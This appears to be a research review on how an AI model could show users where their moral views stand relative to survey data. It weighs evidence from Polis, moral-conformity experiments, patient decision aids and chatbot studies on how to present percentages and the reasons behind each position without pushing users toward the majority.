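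Finally, the software looks for groups with k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest group centre, moves the centres to the middle of their members and repeats. It tries between two and five groups and keeps the number that separates people best. In this example, Ana and Ben form one group and Carla and Dev the other. Eli is equally far from both but has to go into one of them. (A real conversation would need more votes, because Polis normally leaves out people who have voted on fewer than seven statements. It also moves people who skipped many statements outward, since the filled-in averages pull them toward the centre.)

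All five participants in the example want more money for hospices, but the map hides this because their agreement has no effect on anyone's position. The map also hides that Eli's place in the centre, which looks like a moderate view, comes from two passes and a vote that Eli never cast. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that filling in votes attributes attitudes to people that they did not express. Grossi also notes that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that some people can end up in a group whose centre is far from them.

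Anthropic used Polis in 2023 to ask the American public which rules its chatbot should follow. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, about 1,000 adults, roughly representative of the country, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Participants broadly agreed on most statements, but Polis identified two opinion groups. Each person cast 34 votes on average, about 3% of the number of statements contributed. Organizers can reject statements before anyone votes on them, so each person probably voted on a larger share of the available statements, but the software must still have filled in many missing votes.

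The two groups are weaker evidence of a divide than they seem, because Polis is designed never to report fewer than two. It reported exactly two in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a number. The number can also depend on the order of events, because Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Gelauff does not consider either number more correct.

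An assistant that draws on a Polis conversation should therefore rely on the votes on single statements. It can say "Of the people who voted on this statement, 70% agreed, as you do", which reports how participants voted, rather than "You belong to group B", which depends on a procedure that might have put the user in a different group. Either comparison covers only the people who took part.

### Opinion Space

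The US State Department used an earlier tool, Opinion Space, to ask people around the world about foreign policy. Nieman Lab described how visitors moved a slider between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" for each statement, then saw their answers as a single dot on a map with everyone else's. They could explore the map and read what people elsewhere on it had written.

In *Opinion space*, Goldberg, Bitton and colleagues (2010) compared the Opinion Space tool with a chronological list of comments. People read a similarly diverse set of comments in both. With Opinion Space, they were significantly more engaged, and they agreed with the comments more and respected them more.

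This is encouraging, but the map may not be the reason. Opinion Space also highlighted comments that users with a range of perspectives had found insightful, and people may simply have respected better comments. The increase in agreement could mean that people found common ground, or that they gave in to views the tool had made prominent.

### What a conditional view loses

Take again the user who accepts assisted dying for someone with weeks to live but not for someone with depression. On a scale from "never" to "always", they might answer "rarely" or "usually", depending on which patients come to mind. In Wahl-O-Mat they might choose "neutral", which counts as halfway between agreeing and disagreeing. A user who answered "neutral" to everything would match every party by at least 50%. In Polis they might pass, and the software would treat them like someone with no opinion.

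Asking more questions preserves the conditions in a user's view only if the tool keeps the answers separate. Besides listing matches, smartvote draws a chart with eight axes and places each voter on an axis by averaging the relevant answers. Suppose an axis for assisted dying had one question about terminal illness and one about dementia. A voter who answers yes to the first and no to the second would be placed at the midpoint, and so would a voter who gives the opposite answers, even though they disagree on both questions. Even people who give identical answers may have opposite reasons, so some tools collect arguments as well as votes.

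An assistant has an advantage over these tools because it can put the condition into words. It could write: "You think a doctor may help someone who has weeks to live, but not someone with depression. In April 2026, Napolitan News Service asked 1,000 registered US voters who should be eligible, and 32% chose the answer closest to yours, people with severe physical illnesses and less than six months to live. The question was about eligibility, so it doesn't show how many people share your moral view."

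## Showing the numbers without pushing the user toward the majority

Showing users where their moral view sits can change that view. A user who thinks assisted dying is wrong may feel less sure after reading that only 35% of US adults agree, even though nobody has given them a reason to doubt it. In experiments, people often shift their views toward the figures they see, usually slightly. The size of the shift depends on whose views the figures describe and how one-sided the figures are.

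### Three ways a number can move someone

Showing the numbers can influence users through anchoring. Someone who has just read "35%" and then rates assisted dying from 0 to 100 may choose a lower number than they otherwise would. This can happen even when the first number is irrelevant, such as a page number. Users may also treat other people's views as evidence, because a majority that rejects a view may have noticed something its holder missed. Or they may agree with a group to feel part of it or to avoid its disapproval. Psychologists call the last two effects informational and normative influence.

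These affect a user's autonomy differently. A user can examine the reason "Most people disagree with me, so I may have missed something." Nobody would accept a page number as a reason for a moral view. The wish to belong may be a good reason to keep quiet at a family dinner, but it has no bearing on whether assisted dying is wrong.

An experiment could tell the three apart by showing everyone the same number, say 20, before they rate an act from 0 to 100. The researchers would vary where the number comes from and who will see the rating. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

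| What the researchers change | Anchoring | Others' views as evidence | Wanting to belong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 20 is a random number, not a poll result | Ratings still shift | No shift | No shift |
| The people polled had studied the question | No difference | Larger shift | No difference |
| The people polled belong to the participant's own group | No difference | Perhaps a larger shift | Larger shift |
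| The group will see the participant's rating | No difference | No difference | Larger shift |

The comparison in the third row can't show whether people follow their own group because they want to belong or because they think it has better judgment. The comparison in the fourth row can miss some of the wish to belong, since people may want to be a good Catholic or a good Democrat even when nobody is watching. None of the experiments below includes all four comparisons, but several provide some evidence.

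### What opinion charts do to opinions

In *Polarizing Political Polls*, Holder and Bearfield (2023) tested whether charts of public opinion change their readers' opinions. They recruited US Democrats and Republicans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

In the first experiment, 927 people saw one of three charts. One showed how many US adults supported each of nine gun policies, another added separate figures for Democrats and Republicans, and the third, a control, was about bake sales. The party figures exaggerated the real divide. For example, the chart put Republican support for banning assault weapons at 25%, when a recent poll had found 37%. Participants then rated their own support for several gun policies from 0 to 100.

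Political moderates who saw the national chart supported gun restrictions more, and the chart showed that these restrictions were popular. Among people who saw the party chart, moderate conservatives gave more support to policies that Republicans favored, and the most conservative participants gave more support to gun restrictions. The chart showed that a quarter to a third of Republicans favored those restrictions, so the most conservative participants may have found their party less opposed than they were.

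The second experiment had 1,212 participants and used less familiar policies, such as importing prescription drugs from Canada. For each of five policies, the researchers drew random figures that averaged 66 for the party in favor and 33 for the party against. The national figure was the midpoint of the two. Some participants saw the national figure, some saw both parties' figures, some read a sentence such as "Democrats tend to favor and Republicans tend to oppose" the policy, and a control group saw a neutral picture.

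| What participants saw | Change in support when their group opposed the policy | Gap between the two parties' average support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral picture | (comparison group) | 11.7 points |
| National chart | −3.2 points (d = 0.13) | Not significantly different |
| Party sentence, no numbers | −4.7 points (d = 0.18) | 15.1 points |
| Party chart | −4.9 points (d = 0.19) | 19.8 points |

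These shifts are small. If ratings are bell-shaped, a d of 0.13 means that about 45% of the people who saw the national chart would support a policy more than the average person in the control group does, compared with 50% if the chart had no effect. Figures showing that the group favored a policy had no clear average effect. Holder and Bearfield think this is because the invented figures usually made policies look less popular than they were. For instance, people in the control group rated a rule requiring self-driving cars to have a human driver at 82, while the charts showed Democrats at about 33.

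Anchoring can't explain all of this, because the sentence contained no numbers and still lowered support about as much as the party chart did. The party chart always showed one high and one low figure, yet support fell when the low figure was for the participant's own party. People were evidently responding to what their group thought, either because they took it as evidence or because they wanted to belong. The chart widened the gap between the parties by 4.7 points more than the sentence did, which could be because of the picture or the exact numbers, since the chart had both.

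In the third experiment, the researchers tried to design a chart that would bring the parties closer together. They added dots for individual people to show how much each party disagreed internally and how far the parties overlapped. The experiment covered estate taxes and nuclear energy and had 750 participants. The party version backfired, and the gap between the parties was 31.8 points, 12.9 more than in the control group. A national version with dots made no significant difference.

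A designer can rely more on the party results than on the national one. The drop of 3.2 points depends on the method of analysis, and the researchers found no significant effect with an alternative method. They did not measure anyone's view beforehand, so the experiments compare groups and can't show how many people changed their minds. Most participants in the second experiment had little reason to hold a firm opinion on the policies. Someone who has thought about abortion for years would probably move less, particularly if the figures were real and roughly what they expected.

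### Majorities in moral dilemmas

Experiments on moral dilemmas are closer to the kind of question where users would be shown how their view compares with others'. In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect* (2017), Bostyn and Roets asked people whether to harm one person in order to save others, in dilemmas like the runaway trolley. Some participants also saw made-up percentages that supposedly showed how earlier participants had answered. In two studies, people conformed strongly to a majority that refused to do harm but very little to a majority that accepted it. Bostyn and Roets suggest that people are reluctant to appear willing to sacrifice someone, which would mean the effect is partly about reputation.

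The asymmetry may come from the choice of dilemmas. Fedorov (2024), in *An Experimental Analysis of Moral Conformity*, ran three similar experiments online in Russia. The first two had 72 and 130 participants. Before each of 12 dilemmas, they read that 75% to 85% of people had answered one way. A majority in favor of doing harm to save more people raised the number of "yes" answers by about one in 12, while a majority against had no detectable effect, which is the reverse of the original result.

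Fedorov noticed that most participants already answered "no" to most of the dilemmas, so a "no" majority had little room to move them. In the third experiment, with 143 people, the invented majority therefore always contradicted the answer that had been more common in the control group. This time, both "yes" and "no" majorities shifted people's answers. If one person is picked at random from the group shown majorities and another from the control group, the odds are about 1.9 to 1 that the first gave more "yes" answers on the dilemmas with "yes" majorities, and about 2.1 to 1 that they gave more "no" answers on the dilemmas with "no" majorities.

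Anchoring is an unlikely explanation here, because participants answered yes or no and had no scale on which a number could shift their answers. Conformity fits the results better. Each experiment also included dilemmas with nearly even figures, between 43% and 57%, and on these the participants answered much like the control group. This is not surprising, since such figures hardly favor either side, but it is encouraging for placement because real opinion on contested questions is often divided this way.

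These experiments have weaknesses. Fedorov points out that 75 of the 91 people in Bostyn and Roets's first study were women. All ten of their dilemmas came with a clear majority, so participants may have grown suspicious after seeing so many people willing to kill. Fedorov's own samples were small and mostly young. In *Applying an Advice Taking Approach to Moral Cognition Research*, Hennig and Rebholz repeated the original design with 242 people and found the same asymmetry, which is evidence against a fluke. But their results come from the abstract of a withdrawn conference talk, so they deserve less weight than those of a full paper.

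People can also conform to a group they can see and hear. In *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2024), 120 adults answered dilemmas on Zoom, either alone or after four actors had answered. Hearing the actors changed people's answers on half of the dilemmas and in the total across dilemmas. In *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024), 103 people judged others' moral character in private and again two weeks later among real people, and group pressure led to changes in the private judgments. People may feel less pressure from text on a screen. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people conformed when everyone answered aloud, but not when they read the others' answers on a computer and typed their own.

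*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared pressure from a human group with pressure from an AI model. The researchers, from a laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, assigned 165 people to four groups and had them judge 18 dilemmas. A control group judged them without influence. In the second group, each participant joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer aloud. The participant spoke third from last, then filled in an individual form. The other two groups heard recordings of a robotic voice, which they took for an AI. One group heard only its answers, while the other also heard a sentence or two of reasons. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the AI gave an answer that most people would reject.

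The researchers' index, on which a lower number means more conformity, averaged 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The human group and the AI that gave reasons did not differ significantly, but the AI that gave none had clearly less influence than either (d of about 0.8). So giving reasons made the AI more persuasive, which it did not do in the footbridge experiment with ChatGPT's advice.

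In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote on the individual form, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that did not. Many people evidently went along with the group in public without believing it, as the wish to belong predicts. People who heard the AI had no group to please and so had little reason to say one thing and write another. Their matching answers therefore don't show that the AI's reasons changed their minds, as Venerina and colleagues conclude. The index is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines it as distance from the control group's answers and counts a smaller distance as more conformity, even though the control group had nobody to conform to.

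A private chat with an assistant is more like the individual form than the video call, so the fear of open disapproval should matter less there. Percentages could still influence users, though, because they influenced Fedorov's participants, who also answered online with no group in front of them.

### When a number frees people to act

Showing the figures is useful mainly because people are often wrong about what others think, and the mistake can keep them from acting on their own views.

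The best evidence comes from Saudi Arabia, where women needed approval from a male guardian, typically a husband or father, before taking a job. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that the vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. The sample was 500 married men, according to *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL.

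Bursztyn and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of men in their sample how much support there really was for women working outside the home. These men became more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Signing up had a cost, so the result rests on more than survey answers. Four months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for work outside the home than the wives of men who weren't told. In a separate experiment with a local company, telling women about the actual support also made them more likely to choose such work.

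A man who already supported women working had been conforming to a majority that did not exist. The correction freed him to act on a view he had reasons for, so his wish to belong helped his autonomy. For a man who opposed women working, the same figure would have been pressure to change. A designer can't tell which effect a number will have without knowing the user's own view and what the user believes others think.

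People misjudge others' views more on some questions than on others. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimate of support for women's employment, but found markedly different patterns on questions about how a mother's job affects her family. An assistant therefore shouldn't tell users that others agree with them more than they think unless a survey has measured both people's views on that question and their guesses about others' views.

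People's beliefs about others can also change while their own views stay the same. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to the participant's party or the opposing one, and had it agree or disagree with the participant. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them.

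After people talked to a chatbot from the opposing party that agreed with them, they saw that party as 11.3 points closer to their own position on a 100-point scale. They also felt 4.3 points warmer toward it. Their own positions did not change significantly, which is what a designer of placements would want. At least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared, except that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their position. Participants found the conversations most satisfying when the chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them.

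The study supports placement only indirectly, since talking to a chatbot that plays an agreeable Republican is different from seeing survey results about Republicans. Kim and colleagues also did not check whether people's new beliefs about the parties were more accurate. With survey figures, users would at least learn something true, but the effect of seeing them once might fade just as fast.

### When a number hardens a view or excuses bad conduct

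Learning that others agree can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) asked 59 people 15 general-knowledge questions, showed them another participant's answer and confidence, and let them revise their own. People kept their answer 53% of the time, compromised 43% and adopted the other person's answer 4%. When the two answers were already close, people tended to keep theirs and become more confident. After people had seen each other's answers, high confidence was a less reliable sign of accuracy.

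These were factual questions, each paired with one other person's answer. Moral questions have no answer key to check whether someone's confidence is misplaced. A user who reads that 70% of the country shares their view may reasonably feel less alone, but if they also stop listening to the other 30%, seeing where their view sits has made their thinking worse. None of the moral experiments above measured confidence, so nobody knows how common this is.

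Figures can also give people an excuse to behave worse. In an experiment reported in 2007, the psychologist Wesley Schultz and colleagues left notes on the doors of about 290 California households, comparing each household's energy use with the neighborhood average. Households above the average cut their use, but those below it used more. When the researchers added a hand-drawn smiling face to the notes for low users, the increase largely disappeared.

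Moral views could shift in the same way. Someone who refuses to call in sick when healthy might become less strict about it after learning that most people see nothing wrong with it. An assistant that withholds its verdict can't use the smiling face as a remedy, because the face is a verdict that the household is doing the right thing. A moral survey may even convey approval unintentionally. It reports what people approve of rather than what they do, so users can read "70% find this acceptable" as permission.

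### Choosing a display

No experiment has tested any of the following choices on moral questions that people ask an AI assistant. The available evidence is more relevant to some choices than to others.

| Display choice | Closest evidence | Tested on moral questions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for the user's view before showing figures | People who had already answered still moved toward majorities | Yes, on dilemmas |
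| Show a national figure instead of a party breakdown | The party chart divided people and the national one did not | No, on policies |
| Show the full distribution instead of one majority figure | Nearly even figures had no detectable effect, but nobody compared the two displays | Partly, on dilemmas |
| Show several populations | Party charts show two, and people followed their own | No |
| Give numbers only on request | None | No |

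Asking users for their answer first keeps the figures from influencing it, but does less to protect their view once they see the figures. In another part of their study, Hennig and Rebholz had 483 people answer each dilemma, see invented percentages and answer again, and majorities on both sides influenced the final answers. Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory, in *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, had 363 people rate moral decisions alone and again after seeing other people's ratings, and the participants tended to conform. Wolff found that people who had already decided a moral question were much less likely to stick to their decision when advice opposed it.

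However, Holder and Bearfield chose not to ask for views beforehand, partly because their pilot studies suggested that asking would weaken the charts' effect, as people try to stay consistent. The second question may explain the difference, since asking people again right after showing them a majority can suggest that they ought to reconsider. An assistant can instead ask once, show the figures beside the user's answer and leave any revision to the user.

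Before showing the figures, the assistant could also ask, "What share of people in your country do you think agree with you?" The answer would show whether the user misjudges what others think, as the Saudi men did. But asking makes the user think about popularity before they have thought about the question itself, so it makes more sense as an option than as a routine step.

The evidence favors showing national figures rather than group figures by default. Party figures moved people toward their own side and widened the gap between the parties. The same could happen with religion, which divides Americans on assisted dying even more than party does. A user who has mentioned being Catholic may still want to know what other Catholics think, and the assistant can offer those figures. It should not add them unasked, because the group a user identifies with is the one most likely to sway them.

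The full distribution is usually better than a single majority figure. On assisted dying, an assistant could truthfully write that "63% of Americans don't think it is morally wrong", but this figure combines two groups who disagree about whether the practice is a moral issue. The full result of 35, 34 and 29 percent shows no majority. Where opinion is lopsided, the full distribution will show that too, and replacing the numbers with "most people" is unlikely to reduce the influence on the user, since the party sentence lowered support about as much as the chart. Elaborate pictures are no safer, as the clouds of dots showed. A short table or a plain sentence giving the percentage for every answer is enough.

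Showing several populations does not always stop one majority from looking final, because people shown a chart of opinion by party followed their own party. Comparisons with other countries or earlier years may work better because they don't set rival camps against each other. An American who opposed interracial marriage in 1968 was in the majority at home but would have been in the minority in Sweden. That person would have learned from both countries' figures that the majority was local. Holder and Bearfield also suggest grouping people by geography instead of party, but they have not tested it.

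Giving numbers only on request suits users who came for help with a decision and don't want to hear what strangers think. But users who wrongly believe they are alone in their view have no reason to ask, so they miss the numbers. A reasonable compromise is a brief offer, such as "There is a national survey on this. Would you like to see how people answered?" If the user asked what other people think, the assistant should skip the offer and show the figures.

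## Adding the reasons behind each position

Learning that 35% of US adults also call assisted dying wrong, for example, doesn't help users explain that view or defend it against an objection. The obvious remedy is to add the reasons people on each side give.

Reasons supply the understanding that Alison Hills finds missing when people take their moral beliefs from others. A user who knows that some opponents of assisted dying fear pressure on disabled patients can ask whether a safeguard would remove that fear. Reasons also reveal disagreements among people who give the same survey answer. One opponent may believe that killing is always wrong, while another may distrust hospitals that need to save money. Only the second might accept a law with strict oversight.

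Adding reasons also gives the assistant more ways to influence the user, because it has to choose and word them. A weak argument can hurt a position more than no argument. Users may also fail to weigh the reasons they read. Landes and colleagues found that a model's advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with absurd ones. So an assistant probably has to get users to do something with the reasons, and people in medicine have the most experience with that.

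### How decision aids work

A decision aid helps a patient choose between options without recommending one. It may be a pamphlet, a video or a website, and it supplements the talk with a clinician, according to *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a summary from Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence.

In *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026) describe how 202 patients, policy makers, researchers and clinician researchers from 26 countries agreed on the latest international standards for patient decision aids. The standards contain seven criteria that every decision aid must meet, ten that reduce the risk of biased decisions and 54 optional ones.

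*International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria for patient decision aids. An aid has to describe the health condition, state the decision and say whom it is for. It has to list the options, including doing nothing where relevant, with the benefits and harms of each. It also has to ask patients which benefits and harms matter most to them, or describe what living with the consequences is like. The criteria against bias include a balanced presentation, citations, a date and a clear statement of who paid for the aid.

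*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) describes 13 kinds of exercise for values clarification, which means asking patients what matters to them. Patients may mark which pros and cons matter to them, rank the features of a treatment, or divide a fixed number of points among those features. In "social matching", patients watch several characters make the decision and pick the one they identify with. This exercise is the most like a placement, but it matches patients with someone's way of deciding and doesn't tell them how common that way is.

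Another exercise, multicriteria decision analysis, calculates which option best fits the patient's answers. Suppose a patient with a worn knee divides ten points between relieving pain and avoiding surgery, and gives them 7 and 3. In this invented example, the aid scores a knee replacement 9 out of 10 for pain relief and 0 for avoiding surgery, and scores exercise 5 and 10. The weighted totals are

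replacement = 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 0 = 6.3

exercise = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5

Exercise fits slightly better. If the patient had split the points 8 and 2, the totals would be 7.2 and 6.0, and the replacement would fit better. This comes close to a verdict, but it depends on the patient's own priorities, as does the advice of Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral adviser.

Witteman and colleagues combined trials of 43 exercises. Compared with no exercise, or with simply encouraging patients to think about what matters, the exercises reduced the share of people who chose against their own values by four percentage points. They also reduced decisional conflict, which is a person's uncertainty and unease about a choice, by 0.20 standard deviations. Both effects are small. Multicriteria decision analysis led to more choices that matched people's values than the other methods. That may be partly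 because it shows people which option matches their values, so anyone who picks that option counts as a success.

### What the trials found

The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, compares decision aids with usual care in 209 trials covering 107,698 participants and 71 decisions.

| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Trials | Certainty |
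| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Decisional conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 58 | High |
| Decisional conflict from unclear values | 7.9 points lower | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |
| Informed choice that matches one's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
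| Regret | No difference | 22 | High |

If 20 out of 100 patients would normally leave the decision to their clinician, a ratio of 0.72 means about 14 would do so after using a decision aid. The reviewers are less certain about the match between choices and values because only a small share of the trials reported it.

Patients who used decision aids felt better informed and clearer about their values than patients who received usual care, and they did not regret their choices more. This addresses the worry that people will feel lost without a recommendation. But the trials do not show that withholding a recommendation is better than giving one, because "usual care" in the review meant general information, a risk assessment, a summary of clinical guidelines, material on another topic or nothing at all. A doctor who gave the same information as a decision aid and then a recommendation might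 do just as well.

### Telling patients what others chose

Reporting what other patients chose is not among the criteria that Stacey and colleagues list for decision aids. An aid that did so could easily break the rule that it must be "neutral, unbiased, non-directive".

In two online experiments, more than 4,000 women imagined that they'd had surgery for breast cancer and had to decide about chemotherapy. They were more interested in chemotherapy when they read that it was popular with other women. Exact figures, used in the first experiment, had a larger effect than phrases such as "most women", used in the second. In Holder and Bearfield's experiment, by contrast, a sentence about the parties lowered support about as much as a chart did. Neither comparison concerns a moral question, so designers don't yet know whether words put less pressure on users than numbers do.

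*Decision-making ethics in regards to life-sustaining interventions* examines two cases in which a physician mentioned other patients' choices after the patient had already had a chance to state a preference. In one case, the patient was reluctant to choose, and the physician used other people's decisions to support a particular option. In the other, the patient had expressed a preference, but the physician treated it as inadequate. The paper calls such references nudges, which are ways of presenting options that influence people's choices.

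An assistant that asks for the user's view before showing the survey results should decide, before it knows the answer, whether to show or offer them. If the results appear only when the user gives an unusual answer, they amount to an objection.

Patients' stories can also sway readers. *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?* reviews experiments in which a story in a written decision aid made participants more likely to choose what the narrator had chosen. Pictograms of the statistics helped counter this effect in an experiment on angina, but a summary table did not in one on dialysis. An account of a dying parent's last weeks could similarly sway users toward either side of the debate on assisted dying. It may teach them something that an abstract argument leaves out, but an assistant that includes a story for only one position is no longer balanced.

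### Where medicine is a poor guide

A woman deciding about chemotherapy needs to know how much it lowers the chance that her cancer will return, and much of the benefit of decision aids comes from teaching patients facts like this. A user who asks about assisted dying also has facts to learn, but people who know all of them still disagree.

A patient's choice is also largely their own business, so researchers can count it as a success when the choice matches the patient's values, as when someone who dreads surgery chooses exercise over a knee replacement. On moral questions, people dispute the values themselves, and the choice often affects others, including animals. A slaveholder's conduct could match his values perfectly and still be wrong. An exercise about a moral question should therefore show users what their view rests on and then help them question it.

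Some medical decisions have this moral side too. Parents can use a decision aid about prenatal screening to learn what a test detects and how often it is wrong, but not whether it would be right to end a pregnancy because of the result.

### Tools that collect reasons from the public

Researchers have built tools that show the reasons behind people's positions on political questions. Travis Kriplean and colleagues at the University of Washington developed ConsiderIt and used it in 2010 for the Living Voters Guide, a website about nine measures on the ballot in Washington State. Users placed themselves on a scale from opposing to supporting a measure and listed pros and cons, writing their own points or adopting other people's. The site then showed which points mattered most to supporters, opponents and people in between.

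This is close to a placement with reasons attached. Users often listed both pros and cons, and adopted points from people who disagreed with them. But the site's visitors were volunteers and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the tool changed anyone's views, or whether its users were already more open-minded than other voters. Points written by the public can also be false, so for the 2012 election, users could ask librarians at the Seattle Public Library to check factual claims.

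The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, is designed to find common ground. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through reasoned discussion. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selects one. The members criticize that statement, and the system revises it.

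The experiments had 5,734 participants in all. People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the discussion. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public gave similar results.

Moving closer together is an achievement for a group that must make a joint decision, but for a single user it could just as well be conformity. The eight-point shift is therefore not a reason to use such a system to show users where their view sits. The round of criticism is more useful to a designer because it lets people object when someone else has stated their view badly.

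### Chatbots that balance, oppose or agree

An assistant can also present reasons in a conversation. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment. A balanced chatbot answered each message with one argument for the participant's view and one against. An opposing chatbot always disagreed with the participant, and a reinforcing one always agreed.

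| Chatbot | Participants | Changed their opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 29 | 31% |
| Opposing | 27 | 59% |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 33% |

Almost a third of the people who talked to the balanced chatbot changed their answer, but everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so nobody knows how many would have changed their answer anyway. The researchers sorted the answers into support, opposition and no clear stance, and counted a move from "I agree" to "I am not sure" as a change. If 30% of people would have changed their answer without a chatbot, the balanced one had almost no effect. If only 10% would have, it changed the minds of about one person in five. The result for the reinforcing chatbot suggests that the share who would have changed anyway is high, because people rarely give up a view when someone agrees with it.

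Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, although a summary table in the paper also lists the difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots as significant. Even the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots has a p-value of about 0.03, which would miss the stricter threshold of 0.0167 that the researchers used for another set of three comparisons. The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants gave their second opinion before or after the next stage, in which they chatted with a research assistant who disagreed with them at first and then worked toward a consensus. If they gave it afterwards, the assistant caused some of the changes.

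A larger experiment includes the comparison that this one lacks. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on a political issue such as postal voting. Most argued with an AI that took the other side, while 58 wrote an essay alone. Among people who defended their own view, those who argued with the AI moved further toward the opposite side than those who wrote essays (Cohen's d = 0.43). The essay groups were small, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

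People who argued against their own view changed it no more with the AI than with the essay. Right after the task, those who used the AI also reported understanding the other side's perspective less than the essay writers did (d = 0.53), though Zhu and colleagues had expected the AI to increase understanding. People may learn more from thinking up the other side's reasons on their own than from arguing with an AI, at least in the short run.

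An assistant that always opposes the user is therefore trying to persuade them, whatever its designer intends. Users also trust it less. In Song and colleagues' study, participants rated their trust in the opposing chatbot at 4.56 out of 7, compared with 5.49 for the balanced one. Opposition suits a user who asks for the best case against their view, but it is a poor default when the reply is meant to let users reach their own conclusion.

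Reasons may also broaden people's thinking without changing their conclusion. *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (Choi, 2026), a pilot study, asked 29 people whether a company should disclose a product defect. Those who had to use AI considered an average of 2.30 kinds of perspective, such as legal or technical, compared with 0.87 among those who could not use it. Most people in every group favored disclosure. Choi recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so something other than AI use may explain the difference in perspectives.

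### Training a model to cover more views

An assistant must identify every main position before it can give users the reasons behind each one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* shows how to train a model to cover more of them.

The researchers started with a collection of social situations, each with a reference list of at least five perspectives. During training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each answer. The program compares the perspectives in the answer with those on the list, using a second model that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. It pairs two perspectives only if each is the other's closest match and they are similar enough, and it uses each perspective only once. Otherwise a single vague sentence could count as several views. The two main scores are

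coverage = reference perspectives with a match / all reference perspectives

uniqueness = distinct perspectives in the answer / all perspectives in the answer

Suppose the list has five perspectives. The model gives four, three of which match perspectives on the list, while the fourth nearly repeats one of the others. Coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, and uniqueness is 3/4, or 0.75. The reward counts coverage five times as much as uniqueness and includes a small bonus for the right format. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers that score above their group's average. When the researchers left out the uniqueness score, the model's answers kept getting longer because it padded them to raise coverage.

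On the researchers' own test, a trained model with 8 billion parameters averaged 47.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, averaged 39.2 when instructed to give several perspectives. On a separate benchmark, OP-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 0.441 against 0.428. The trained models' lead on the first test may therefore come partly from training on the same kind of reference list that the test uses.

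The list is a more serious problem for a designer. A language model wrote the original perspectives and people reviewed them, but the researchers acknowledge that the list may favor the values of majority groups. A high score means that an answer resembles the list, which doesn't show that anyone who holds a view would accept the argument given for it. Coverage also counts every perspective equally, whether 2% or 60% of people hold it. A designer can use such a model to check for forgotten positions, but needs other sources for how many people hold each view and for the wording of the arguments.

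### Putting reasons and numbers together

The survey's answer options are a good starting point for choosing which positions to include, because the assistant needs the same positions for the placement. It should split an option when people choose it for very different reasons, as with the two opponents of assisted dying above. It should also add any serious position the survey left out and say that it has no figure for that position. If an argument relies on a false factual claim, the assistant can report that people make the argument but should correct the claim in the same sentence.

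People who hold a position should recognize the argument for it as their own. The assistant can draw on their own writing, such as a statement by a disability rights group, instead of their opponents' descriptions. Designers can also show drafts to people on each side and revise them based on the feedback, as the Habermas Machine does within a group. Under the standards for decision aids, a similar check by undecided patients is desirable. *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids* (2021) also recommends experiments to find out whether a new component biases people's thinking. Designers could similarly test whether each side approves of the reply equally often.

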